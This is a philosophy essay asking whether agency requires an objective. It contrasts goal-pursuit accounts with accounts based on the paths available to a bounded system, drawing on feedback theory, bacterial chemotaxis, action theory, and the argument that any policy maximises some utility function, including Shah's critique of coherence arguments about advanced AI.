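# Does agency require an objective? Goal pursuit and the paths open to a bounded system

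## What is the difference between explaining an agent by its objective and by the paths open to it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. People readily see that a dog chasing a ball is doing something while the ball is only rolling. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, describes doings as events that seem to have a point, and researchers usually explain agents in a similar way, by what they are trying to bring about. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, report that agency is commonly seen as a system's capacity to regulate its internal states towards goals of its own making. A rival approach begins with where the agent could get to from its current situation, given the energy, time, information and computing power it has.

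Suppose a driver pulls a little past an empty parking bay, shifts into reverse and backs in. We can explain this by her objective. She wanted the car to face outward so that she could leave easily later, and she thought backing in would achieve that. We can also explain it by the routes open to her. *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (Shavit, 2026) calculates the clearances for one particular car, bay, aisle and starting position. With one switch between forward and reverse, the car can back in while staying at least 44 centimetres from every obstacle, but going in nose first it can keep no more than about 17 centimetres clear. A second switch raises the nose-first clearance to at least 28 centimetres, and with unlimited switches both ways in allow half a metre. Backing in therefore leaves more room for a driver who doesn't want to shuffle back and forth, whether or not she likes parking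 that way.

This answer still depends partly on an objective, though. Shavit's measure takes five inputs: the shape of the car, the shape of the surroundings, the limits on steering and gears, the starting state, and a goal set, meaning the acceptable ways of standing in the bay. Without the goal set there is nothing to compare, since a car in an aisle can also drive on. An older idea that Shavit discusses comes closer to doing without an objective. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks described a "field of safe travel", made up of all the paths a car could take unobstructed, and they held that this field exists even if the driver fails to notice it. But the car in their account still has a destination, which sets its speed.

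Everyday explanations often combine the two approaches. Elster (2015), in *Constraints*, finds both in the remark "He did the best he could." The man's desires or preferences determine what counts as best, and his opportunities and abilities determine what he could do. We can understand the remark without choosing between the two, but there is a dispute about which of them makes the man an agent at all.

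People have long suspected that the "could" half leaves out the important part. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates grants that he could not be sitting in prison without his bones and sinews, but he denies that they explain why he is sitting there. He thinks that to explain that, one has to know what he sees as good about staying. An explanation like this, which accounts for something by the end it serves, is called teleological (from the Greek *telos*, an end or aim).

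### The terms

An objective, or goal, is a condition or a ranking of outcomes that people say a system's behaviour is for. This definition is deliberately loose, to leave room for different accounts of where goals come from. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal more tightly, as a set of world states that an agent desires to achieve by its own action. Differences between the states in the set do not matter for the goal. A driver, for example, does not care whether the car ends up five centimetres further left. That definition places the goal in the agent's desires, but a designer can also assign a goal to a machine from outside, which *A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes from the goals of living things. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, go further and argue that goal-directed behaviour originates in spatial fields outside the entity they direct.

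A trajectory, or path, is a sequence of states that a system and its surroundings pass through. *Life, uh, Finds a Way* (2024) contrasts it with a plan, which is teleological because it represents an intention to go from one state to another. A controller that follows the plan produces a physical trajectory. The plan fails if that trajectory misses the target, but the trajectory itself can't fail because it has no built-in purpose.

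It is easy to slip from explaining an agent by its paths to explaining it by its objective. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a trajectory as a sequence of behaviours, each from the set available at that moment, which includes waiting and deliberate restraint. This definition doesn't mention purpose, but the paper then uses intentions to divide the trajectory into episodes. An episode begins when an intention becomes active and ends when the agent satisfies, suspends or inhibits it, or when it goes dormant again. Parking the car, for example, is an episode. Someone who wants to describe paths without objectives therefore has to be careful even about where a path starts and stops.

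A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each situation or history. A policy can be mistaken for an objective. One test case in *Agents and Devices* (2018) is a system that turns whenever it faces a wall. An observer might say that the system wants to avoid walls, or might describe it with the policy "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The policy produces the same behaviour without stating a purpose, and under that description the system no longer seems to be an agent.

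Every real system is bounded, meaning that it has limited energy, time, information or computing power. Millgram (2019) observes in *Bounded Agency* that recent philosophy has largely tried to characterise the ideal agent, and has affirmed or presumed that we should understand real, defective agency through that ideal. An approach that starts from paths cannot treat limits as a later correction to an ideal, because the limits determine which paths exist. For example, if the driver could change gear without limit, the two ways into the bay would be equally roomy.

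Structural availability here means the set of trajectories a system can reach, given its make-up, limits and surroundings, described without reference to an objective. It does not appear to be an established term in the study of agency, though sociologists of religion use a similar one. König (1999) explains in *Patterns of Movement Recruitment* that they call people structurally available when they lack close emotional bonds and have more free time than most, which makes them easier for a new religious movement to recruit. That use describes people's availability to a movement rather than the paths available to a system. *Freedom as Structured Availability* (2026), a post on a personal blog, is nearer in meaning. It treats freedom as the structure of what is available and what must be given up for it.

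The last clause of the definition, "without reference to an objective", is the hardest to meet. Shavit's clearances do not meet it as they stand, because of the goal set.

### What makes an agent, and what explains an act

A pursuit account holds that a system is an agent because it directs its behaviour towards an objective, while an availability account holds that it is an agent because of the structure of the trajectories available to it. Both accounts are constitutive, meaning that they are about what makes something an agent. An explanatory claim is about why an agent did one thing rather than another. For example, "She wanted to leave quickly" explains why the driver backed in, but it presupposes that she is an agent.

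People often fail to separate the claim that objectives explain an act from the claim that objectives make it an act, partly because the leading theory of action deliberately combines them. On that theory, an event is an intentional action if the agent's own desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way, so the same states do both. But one can accept either claim without the other.

Some philosophers accept the explanatory claim and reject the constitutive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ginet, O'Connor and Lowe the view that agency has its source in a power to initiate action, and that an agent can use this power spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention. They still allow that reasons and intentions can have a strong and even decisive influence on how an agent acts. So on their view the driver's wish to leave quickly may well explain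 her backing in, though she would have been no less an agent had she done it for no reason whatever. (This does not make them availability theorists. They put agency down to a special power and not to the layout of the paths.)

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) reaches a similar combination, but its approach is much closer to an availability account. In this paper, an action always requires the possibility of an alternative action. For an entity to act at a given moment in one trajectory, there must be a second trajectory in which everything outside the entity is the same at that moment but the entity takes another course. No observer in the surroundings could then tell the two cases apart at that moment, so the difference lies with the entity. This definition doesn't include an objective, but it is compatible with the further claim that when an entity has one, the objective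 explains which alternative it took.

One can just as coherently hold the opposite combination, that nothing is an agent without objectives but that objectives explain rather little of who does what. Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980) found in *Social Networks and Social Movements* that whether a person joins a movement depends strongly on being close to members, being available and having emotional ties with people already inside, as well as on being disposed to join. Everyone in such a study, joiner or not, presumably has aims. If two people have much the same aims but only one has free evenings and a friend in the movement, the free evenings and the friend explain why that person joins and the other does not.

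A weaker claim, often made in the same words, is that talk of goals is useful. In Dennett's instrumentalism, the best-known version, it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour successfully. Dennett also decides what counts as an agent this way, but a person can accept that talk of goals is useful without accepting that test for agency. An engineer can say that the wall-turning system "wants" to avoid walls, and predict it perfectly, without believing that it is an agent or that a want makes it turn. An agent can also have objectives that we don't need in order to predict what it will do. A prisoner in a cell with one unlocked door has objectives in as full a sense as anybody, but someone can predict which door he will leave by just by checking the doors.

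Usefulness is also a weak test of whether a system pursues a goal. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), every system with outputs can be understood as if it were goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it models. If they are right, the success of a goal description is not enough to support a pursuit account, because that success depends partly on who is describing the system.

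A constitutive claim can be stronger or weaker. Ferrero thinks some kind of purposiveness is a necessary and distinctive feature of agency. *A Matter of Time* denies that goal-directedness is sufficient for agency in its strong sense. On its account, a system may correct disturbances and return to a state that keeps it going and still not be an agent, because agency also requires an internal adjustment to what has not yet happened. These positions are compatible, since every agent could have an objective even if many non-agents have one too.

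### A creature at a fork

A small invented case helps to keep the two vocabularies apart. A creature is at a place called Start with two units of energy. Each move costs one unit, and the creature must move at every step, so it cannot save energy by waiting. From Start it can go Left or Right. Left leads on to three barren ends, L1, L2 and L3. Right leads on only to R1, a refuge where food renews and where the creature can stay. (Staying counts as its move there, and the food makes up the cost.) Its two units allow it four paths:

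- Start, Left, L1
- Start, Left, L2
- Start, Left, L3
- Start, Right, R1

If we explain the creature by its objective, we might say that it is trying to stay alive, that it can do so at R1, and that going Right leads there. If it goes Left, it has made a mistake, or perhaps it did not know what lay that way. This explanation depends on the objective we gave the creature. If its objective were to reach L2, going Left would be the correct choice, even though it would starve there. We cannot tell from the layout of the fork which objective the creature has.

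The vocabulary of availability has no term for a mistake. In it, we can say that a first move Left leaves three paths open and a first move Right leaves one, that the creature can reach R1 in two moves but not in one, and that it can stay at R1 indefinitely but has no further move from L1, L2 or L3. Strictly speaking, we should also drop the words "barren" and "refuge", since a place is a refuge only for something that needs one, and say only that energy renews at R1 and nowhere else. These facts can all be written down before the creature moves, and they hold whichever way it goes, so they don't determine which way it will go. That requires a selection rule, which is whatever determines which available path the creature takes, or how probable each one is.

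If the creature goes Right, a pursuit account counts it as an agent if it directed the move at something, and the other three paths hardly matter. On an availability account, those paths matter a great deal, and the creature would have been just as much an agent had it gone Left. A marble on a forked track also has more than one place it might end up, but very few people would call it an agent, so a defender of availability has to say what the creature's paths have that the marble's lack. Bacteria make it hard to keep the two accounts separate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their 2009 account, Barandiaran and colleagues hold that even very simple organisms have an intrinsic goal, to go on existing, which they need not represent mentally. If a system can have an objective simply through the way it keeps itself going, then the right structure of paths might bring an objective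 with it, and an availability account would be a pursuit account.

Whether a system needs an objective to be an agent is a separate question from whether the paths available to it are enough to make it one. Answering no to one does not imply answering yes to the other, since someone who believes in pure initiation can answer no to both.

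## What does it take for a system to pursue an objective, and does every action do so?

Pursuit accounts disagree about what it takes to pursue an objective. On some accounts, a system pursues a goal if it corrects its course towards that goal in the right way. On others, it does so if it has an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause its behaviour. A system can meet one condition without the other. A bacterium that swims towards sugar corrects its course but probably represents nothing. A knight looking for the Holy Grail has a clear idea of what he is after but gets no signals from it that he could use to correct his course.

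### Correcting an error

The first kind of account goes back to 1943. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, leaving aside what the behaving object is made of. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as heading for a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has such a final condition. A clock is designed for a purpose and its hands move in an orderly way, but it has no such condition because the movement of its hands isn't meant to end in any particular position.

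Rosenblueth and colleagues single out purposeful behaviours that run on negative feedback, in which the gap between the object's state and the goal (the error) affects what the object does next in a way that reduces the gap. They reserve the word "teleological" for these behaviours, which removes much of what had discredited the word. Earlier writers had taken a final cause to come later than its effect, as if catching the mouse later caused the cat to chase it now. The error exists before the movement it affects, so it can cause that movement in the ordinary way.

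A small calculation shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose that at each step an object corrects its error by a fraction k, so that

new error = (1 − k) × old error

If k is 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If k is 1.5, the object overshoots every time but still gets closer, with errors of 8, −4, 2 and −1. If k is 2.5, the errors are 8, −12, 18 and −27, and each correction takes the object further from the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. Such a patient has no obvious trouble at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

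They suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, but their classification includes purposeful behaviour without it. One example is a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that nothing the frog does can alter the strike. This example can be reconciled with the feedback requirement, since the snake got signals from the frog before it moved. But they also include a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object, although the machine is insensitive to light. The machine never gets a signal from the object, and it is hard to see where its goal could come from except the person who set it.

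The philosopher Ernest Nagel later developed the feedback idea into what he called the system-property view, on which a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised. He relied on two marks of goal-directed behaviour: persistence, a system's tendency to return to its trajectory towards a goal after a disturbance, and plasticity, its tendency to find such a trajectory from many starting points. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a torpedo seeking a ship. If the noise of passing whales draws the torpedo off course, it turns back towards the ship once they have gone, and it can find the ship whether launched from the south or the west.

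Plasticity and persistence both have counterparts in the mathematics of changing systems. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that trajectories approach from the surrounding region, which is called its basin. A plastic system has a wide basin, and a persistent system stays inside the basin when disturbed, so it moves back toward the attractor. In the calculation above, the goal is an attractor whenever k is between 0 and 2, and every starting point is in its basin.

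A marble in a bowl also has an attractor, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push and gets there from anywhere on the side, but few people would say that it is trying to. Nagel excluded the marble because it has no parts that respond to one another. When the target ship moves, by contrast, the sound reaches the torpedo from a new angle, and several parts of the torpedo interact to turn the rudder. He also added a requirement called orthogonality, which says roughly that the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently, so that it takes a mechanism to match them. The torpedo's rudder could stand at any angle wherever the ship went, whereas the marble's height up the side determines how hard gravity pulls it back. This requirement is about which combinations of states are possible for the parts, and it doesn't mention a goal. So to separate pursuit from mere settling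 down, Nagel relies on the kind of structural fact that an availability account starts from.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also treat goals as attractors, though transient ones that form and dissolve as an organism acts, and they add three requirements for genuinely teleological behaviour. The system must initiate an action in relation to the goal, adjust the action (by compensating for disturbances or changing strategy), and end it in a meaningful way, which can mean registering success and moving on, persisting, or giving up coherently. The marble doesn't meet these requirements, since it neither initiates an action nor gives one up. But each requirement refers to the goal, so the attractor is still needed to identify what the goal is.

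### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a good test for accounts of this kind, because biologists know in detail how it finds its way towards nutrients, a process called chemotaxis. It swims by turning several long filaments called flagella. According to *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, flagella that turn counterclockwise form a bundle and drive the cell forward in a straight stretch, called a run, while clockwise rotation makes them fly apart, so that the cell tumbles. Because a tumble points the cell in a random direction, the cell cannot steer, and only the length of its runs can vary.

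*E. coli* can't tell which way the nutrients lie either. Most bacteria are too small to detect a difference in concentration between one end of the body and the other, so they respond only to changes over time, as *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* describes the reactions inside the cell. An enzyme called CheA, attached to receptors in the membrane, picks up phosphate groups and passes them to a small protein, CheY. CheY with its phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to switch to clockwise rotation, which produces a tumble. When an attractant (a chemical that the cell swims towards) binds to a receptor, the receptor suppresses CheA. Less CheY then carries phosphate, so the cell tumbles less often and keeps going in the same direction for longer.

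With only this chain, a cell in a rich spot would stop tumbling and swim straight out the other side. A second, slower loop prevents that. One enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. CheA also passes phosphate to CheB, which makes CheB more active. So when attractant makes CheA less active, CheB removes methyl groups more slowly, and the methyl groups that build up return CheA to its earlier activity. *Rate thresholds in cell signaling have functional and phenotypic consequences* describes early experiments in which tumbling returned exactly to its initial rate within a few seconds of a sudden exposure to nutrients. The methyl groups therefore act as a short memory. The motors are affected by the difference between the concentration now and the concentration a few seconds ago, and the system responds to a change of about one part in a thousand in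 the number of occupied receptors.

The result is a biased random walk. Runs up the gradient last longer than runs down it, so over time the cell drifts up the gradient. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* credits Howard Berg and colleagues, among others, with showing conclusively that *E. coli* works this way.

Nothing in this chain represents a place where there is food. More surprisingly, nothing in it measures an error in the sense of Rosenblueth and colleagues, because the cell has no target concentration. The slower loop is negative feedback, but it restores a rate of tumbling and involves the cell's position only indirectly. Some models of the chemistry have as many as 158 equations, but *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* reports that one or two are often enough to describe the pathways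 that govern the cell's movement. Those one or two equations amount to a policy of tumbling less often while the concentration is rising.

By the standard of persistence and plasticity, though, the cell does pursue something, and Lee and McShea have measured how much. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that take the cell closer to the goal, and R is the share of moves that would do so by chance. In an open channel R is 0.5. They applied this to recordings of *E. coli* in a gradient of attractant and found a persistence of about 0.04 along most of the channel, which means that about 52 moves in every 100 went the right way. If tumbles send the cell up and down the gradient equally often, runs up it need to last only about 8 per cent longer than runs down it to produce that figure.

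Lee and McShea measure plasticity by how much longer the route becomes as the starting point moves further from the goal. A system that always goes straight there scores 1. The bacteria scored 0.714 for one finishing line and 0.502 for another, while a person searching with one fingertip for a heat source hidden under a metal plate scored about 0.18. Lee and McShea warn against concluding that bacteria are better at this than people, since the tasks were so different. The recordings also favoured the bacteria, because cells that did not reach the line during filming were not counted. A safer finding is that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria combined low persistence with high plasticity, while the person combined high persistence with low plasticity.

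These measurements are a problem for defining agency by pursuit. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, and in at least two dimensions, the definition has to specify how much of each makes an agent, and Lee and McShea deliberately offer no threshold. The measurements also depend on assuming a goal. Lee and McShea chose the first finishing line arbitrarily. The attractant in the channel was a substance that *E. coli* cannot metabolise, so if the cells' goal was food, there was none at the other end.

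### When the goal isn't there

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal object in 1959. If a cat crouches at a mousehole the day after the mouse died, most people would say the cat is trying to catch a mouse, though there is no mouse to send it signals. Scheffler pointed out that people have also searched for the philosopher's stone, which never existed. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up.

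A feedback theorist could respond by choosing a goal that does exist. This works fairly well for the bacteria, since we can say that they pursue higher concentrations of the attractant, which the channel supplied. But the cat is already next to the hole, so the goal of being there doesn't explain why it crouches with its eyes on the opening. The theorist could instead consider what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, since signals from the mouse would then guide its pounce. That helps with the cat, but no one can say what signals from the philosopher's stone would be like. Nagel's view has a related difficulty, because it requires that a goal-directed system be capable of reaching its goal, and people sometimes pursue what is impossible.

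Okasha concludes that attempts to make the systems view work have arguably failed. In his opinion, no version has managed to rule out the marble, pick out a single goal for each process, and allow for goals that are out of reach or don't exist, because a process's actual behaviour is compatible with too many goals. He prefers to look inside the system, as the biologist Ernst Mayr had already done. Mayr held that a goal-directed process follows an evolved program that encodes the goal before the process begins, and that feedback only makes the process more precise. Okasha doubts that genomes are programs in that sense, since they respond too much to their surroundings. He suggests instead that goal-directed processes may all involve an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring the process about. The representation need not be conscious. This account allows for goals that don't exist,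 since a salmon can still represent its stream after the stream has dried up.

Richard Taylor had argued along similar lines in 1950, when he criticised the 1943 paper. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remark that he seems to object to almost everything in the paper, including its criteria for purpose, its definition of behaviour, its use of the word "correlation" and its claim that a system may reach a final condition. His objection to "correlation" is easy to understand, since a boulder that rolls into a valley ends up at a definite distance from every tree there, and none of those distances is its goal. Taylor argued that we can't identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly bringing in human purposes. In his view, purposive behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about,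 though neither has to be conscious. For example, if a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him even if he had never thought about the chair.

A more recent complaint is that feedback accounts leave out the agent. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, draws on European critics of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines, which the 1943 paper helped to found) to argue that a goal must originate in an agent whose goal it is. On this view, a torpedo's goal belongs to the navy. If Nahas is right, the constitutive claim risks being circular, because it explains agency in terms of goals, but a system must already be an agent to have goals of its own. He tries to avoid this by describing agents as systems that pursue a way of life, which brings many goals together over an organism's whole life cycle. This is still a pursuit account, but the pursuer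 is now an organism rather than an error-correcting mechanism.

### Beliefs and desires as causes

The most influential account that places the goal inside the agent is Donald Davidson's. It builds on an idea from Aristotle, which Elizabeth Anscombe shared, that to act intentionally is to act on practical reasoning. One premise of this reasoning gives the agent's goal, and another gives her view of how to reach it. When the driver backs into her parking bay, the first premise comes from her desire to face outward and the second from her belief that backing in will let her do so.

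Davidson argued in 1963 that the desire and the belief must also cause the action. Suppose the driver has both, but backs in only because an attendant waves her back. She has a reason to back in, but it isn't why she does so. Davidson thought that only causation could distinguish this case from the ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers, including Ginet and O'Connor, who hold that an agent can have a goal in acting even if no mental state causes the act, though it adds that most philosophers reject their view.

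Anscombe and Davidson held that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so not everything we do is intentional. For example, a man switches on a light and thereby alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. He alerts the burglar unintentionally, but this is still something he does, because it is the same event as his switching on the light, which is intentional.

An account based on beliefs and desires covers several cases that feedback alone does not. A desire can be for something that does not exist, such as the Grail. A belief can be false, so the account can explain why a person goes to an empty fridge for milk. Feedback may well guide each of her steps, but her belief that the fridge has milk explains why they lead there. The account can also distinguish between goals that always come together. Two people who walk to the same café every morning, one for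 the coffee and one for the company, may look the same until the coffee machine breaks.

The account also faces two difficulties. The best known is that the right desire and belief can cause the right movement in the wrong way. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that letting go would do it, and the thought so unnerves him that his hand slips. He did not let go intentionally, but philosophers have found it very hard to say in general what goes wrong in such cases. The other difficulty is that, on this account, a creature too simple to have beliefs seems not to be an agent at all. Defenders can reply that they are describing only intentional agency, and that simpler kinds also exist.

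That reply lets someone who thinks agency requires an objective combine the two families. On this combined view, an agent either corrects its course towards a goal or acts on a representation of one. An example of agency without an objective would have to meet neither condition.

### The best case for pursuit

The strongest reason to explain agents by their objectives is that they can reach the same end by different means. In Millgram's example, if he kicks a ball towards his car on the far side of a parking lot, a gust of wind may blow it off course, or some children may pick it up. If he walks to the car, he leans into the wind, goes round the children and catches the eye of a driver who isn't looking. The paths he might take have little in common except where they end. If we know that he is going to his car, we can predict that he will get there by some route even if a lorry blocks the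 usual one. We couldn't predict this from a record of his past routes alone, because the new route isn't in it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues made a similar observation about the body. When we lift a glass of water to drink, they wrote, we select the purpose and the movements follow, without our ordering particular muscles to contract in a particular sequence. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a measure based on this idea, which scores behaviour by how well we can predict it by assuming that it optimises a given utility function.

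Experimenters can also look for an objective by changing it. Okasha describes a test from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and is then conditioned to find that food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson counts the pressing as habit. If it stops, the pressing depended on the rat still wanting the food. Dickinson also requires that the animal be sensitive to the causal link between action and reward, so that it can learn when the food starts to depend on a different action. Okasha thinks this second requirement is too strict, but Dickinson argues that rats meet both.

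However, a simple rule can also produce flexible behaviour. *Portia* spiders make detours to reach their prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight, and they seem to scan the ground before they set out, as if planning a route. Experiments have shown that the spider follows a rule of thumb, choosing which way to move at each moment by whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. Someone who assumed the spider had a plan would predict its detours correctly in ordinary terrain, but an experimenter could presumably send it the wrong way by rearranging the lines. So success with one blocked route is only modest evidence for a represented goal. Strong evidence requires tests with many unfamiliar obstacles, or a change in the value of the outcome, as in Dickinson's test.

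Even at its strongest, this case supports the explanatory claim better than the constitutive one. It shows that we need objectives to understand why Millgram's various routes all end at his car, but it leaves open whether somebody who crosses a parking lot with nowhere to go is acting.

### Actions that seem to be for nothing

In "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse collected examples of things people do in the grip of an emotion, such as jumping for joy or ruffling the hair of someone they love. In another example, a woman full of hatred gouges out the eyes in a photograph of her enemy. Hursthouse grants that these people act intentionally and do what they want to do, but she denies that they do it in order to achieve something. The woman, for example, doesn't believe that her enemy will feel it.

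Davidson counted urges and passing fancies among the attitudes that can give someone a reason, so he could answer that the woman had a reason simply because she wanted to gouge out the eyes and believed she was doing so.

This answer is convincing for the photograph. If the woman's fingernail breaks, she will probably reach for scissors. Her movements converge on a picture without eyes, so they have an objective, even if she wants it for no further purpose.

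Jumping for joy is harder to describe as pursuing an objective. We can say that the jumper wanted to jump, but then her objective is just the jump itself, and it can't explain a choice of means because there were no means to choose. If the ceiling is too low, she may whoop instead, and whooping isn't another way of jumping. Both express joy, but it doesn't follow that she jumped in order to express it. The example shows that not every action aims at something beyond itself. It leaves only the very weak claim that whoever acts intentionally wants to do what she is doing.

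Anscombe seems content to link action to intention without also linking it to a further end. In *Intention* (1957), she defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, and she allows the answer "For no particular reason." She says the question still applies in that case, just as "How much money is in your pocket?" still applies when the answer is "None." A man who doodles during a telephone call can therefore be acting intentionally without any further aim.

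Millgram raises a different challenge. He thinks that what matters in agency is staying on track despite disturbances, and that this need not serve an objective. A politician who wants to go on serving his constituents and his party over a long career gets through repeated crises by regularly changing his goals and even his principles. Millgram often hears the objection that serving the constituents is then the goal. He replies that a goal sets a finish line, and no politician ever finishes serving his constituents. The politician also has no stable picture of what serving them involves, since he keeps revising it as he deals with them.

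The lack of a finish line does not show that the politician lacks an objective. Nagel's standard example of a goal-directed process is the body's regulation of the water in the blood, which keeps it at about 90 per cent and is never finished. If an objective can also be a ranking of outcomes, the politician can serve his constituents better or worse without ever being done. The revisions raise a more serious problem, because if his idea of service changes completely over thirty years, no single ranking covers his career. Millgram describes him as staying on track towards his mission, but unless some of the mission's content lasts through the revisions, it is hard to distinguish him from a politician who drifts. The example shows that an agent can outlast any particular objective, but not that an agent can have no objective at all.

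Millgram also describes agents that run on feedback, doing more of whatever is going well and less of whatever is going badly, and picking up new goals along the way. Millgram notes that such agents are vulnerable to addiction, because a drug can act directly on the signal that things are going well. The policy of *E. coli* is close to this and has a similar weakness, as the bacteria in Lee and McShea's recordings swam up a gradient of something they could not eat.

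Small, idle movements are the hardest cases for the view that every action pursues an objective. In *The Will* (1980), Brian O'Shaughnessy described what he called sub-intentional acts, such as idly moving one's tongue. The person has no purpose in making these movements and usually doesn't notice them. Helen Steward has since used such cases, along with fidgeting and jiggling a foot, to argue that philosophers have made agency too much a matter of mental states. In her view, an animal's power to settle how its own body moves is basic to agency.

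Anscombe's question doesn't apply here, because "I wasn't aware I was doing that" is one of the answers that, by her own account, rule it out. The burglar manoeuvre doesn't help either, since the person isn't intentionally doing anything else that the tongue movement could be identical with or result from. A follower of Davidson could suppose an unnoticed desire to move the tongue, but if the only evidence for the desire is that the tongue moves, the desire explains nothing. A feedback theorist could say that the muscles correct small errors as the tongue moves. They probably do, but the pupil also corrects its size as the light changes, and nobody counts that as something a person does, so corrections within a movement can't be what makes it an action.

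David Velleman offers a different defence. He holds that action has a constitutive aim, one that behaviour must have to count as action, much as a state of mind must aim at truth to count as belief. In his 1992 paper, this aim comes from a desire to act in accordance with reasons. He thinks this desire can play the part of the agent because it is the only motive she cannot disown. He can class an idle tongue movement as mere activity, something less than full human action, so he doesn't have to find this aim in it.

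That protects the thesis by narrowing it. Alfred Mele objects to Velleman that an agent who takes part defectively in her action still takes part in it, and the same goes for an agent who does so idly. Anyone who denies that the tongue movement is an action also has to explain how it differs from a hiccup. The obvious difference is that a person who notices her tongue moving can simply stop or carry on, which she usually can't do with hiccups. This is a difference in what is open to her, even before she has formed any wish about her tongue.

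Sub-intentional acts are therefore good counterexamples to the claim that every action pursues an objective, but weaker evidence against the claim that every agent has one. The person who idly moves her tongue also goes shopping and answers letters, and a defender of the second claim can say that her idle movements count as hers only because she also pursues objectives. Refuting this defense would require a creature that only fidgeted and was still an agent, and neither O'Shaughnessy's examples nor Hursthouse's include one.

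## Is there a fact about which objective a system has?

Although Dickinson's test seems to identify what a rat's objective is, a short mathematical argument shows that for any behaviour, there is some objective that fits it. Several researchers have since argued that whether a system has an objective, and which one, depends partly on how we choose to describe the system.

### Every policy maximises something

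Take any system that follows a policy, and suppose for now that the policy gives a definite action in every situation. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. We can define one over complete histories of what the system meets and does:

U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the policy gives, and 0 otherwise

A system that follows the policy always produces a history to which U assigns 1, the highest value, so the policy maximises U. This argument works for any policy. If the policy gives only probabilities, we can assign 1 to every history in which each action had some chance of happening under the policy. The policy still maximises U, though other policies may too.

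Suppose the creature's policy at the fork is to go Left and then to L2, where it starves. If we define an objective function that assigns 1 to the path Start, Left, L2 and 0 to the other three, the creature maximises it perfectly. If the creature goes to the refuge, we can assign 1 to that path instead. There is one such function for each of the four paths, so the creature perfectly maximises one of them whichever path it takes.

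A utility function is even easier to fit to a rock on a hillside. The rock does nothing whatever happens, so we assign 1 to the histories in which it does nothing. If doing nothing is the rock's only option, then it is also optimal under every other utility function, including one that puts a high value on flying.

Rohin Shah uses this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* to argue that nothing about a system's goals follows from its looking like a maximiser of expected utility. He is criticising an argument about advanced AI that starts from theorems about coherent choice. If someone's choices violate expected utility theory, then some other strategy never does worse than theirs and sometimes does better. A superintelligent system would presumably leave no such failures for us to notice, so it would look to us like a maximiser. Shah accepts this much,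 but many people also conclude that the system would pursue goals, perhaps dangerously. He replies that a robot that constantly twitches also maximises some utility function, as does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Nobody can exploit either of them, yet neither seems to pursue a goal.

Shah scores each step separately, with 1 for an action the policy would take given the history so far and 0 for any other. A reader of the post pointed out that this version needs a correction, because departing from the policy can score more than following it. In the fork, suppose the creature's policy is to go Left and then to L2, but also to go on to R1 and stay there if it is ever at Right. If it follows this policy, it scores 1 for each of two moves and then has no moves left. If it goes Right instead, it scores 0 for the first move, but 1 for moving on to R1 and 1 for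 every step it stays there. After four moves it has 3 points, so the policy no longer maximises the function we built for it. The correction is to score every step after the first departure as 0.

The construction also relies on utility depending on whole histories. Suppose a robot pays a coin to swap tea for coffee and then pays another to swap back. If it values coins and its utility depends only on its final drink and remaining coins, it has wasted two coins, but if its utility depends on the history, it may value swapping. Shah agrees that coherence theorems are more interesting when the outcomes are snapshots of the world, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be limited to them.

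The constructed function differs from an ordinary objective, but the difference doesn't show in the fork because only one path leads to each end. Suppose a second path led from Right to L2. A creature that wanted to be at L2 wouldn't mind which way it went, but the constructed function would still assign 1 to only one of the two routes. So the function doesn't capture agents' ability to reach the same end by different means, which was the best reason for explaining them by their objectives.

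### Too many objectives

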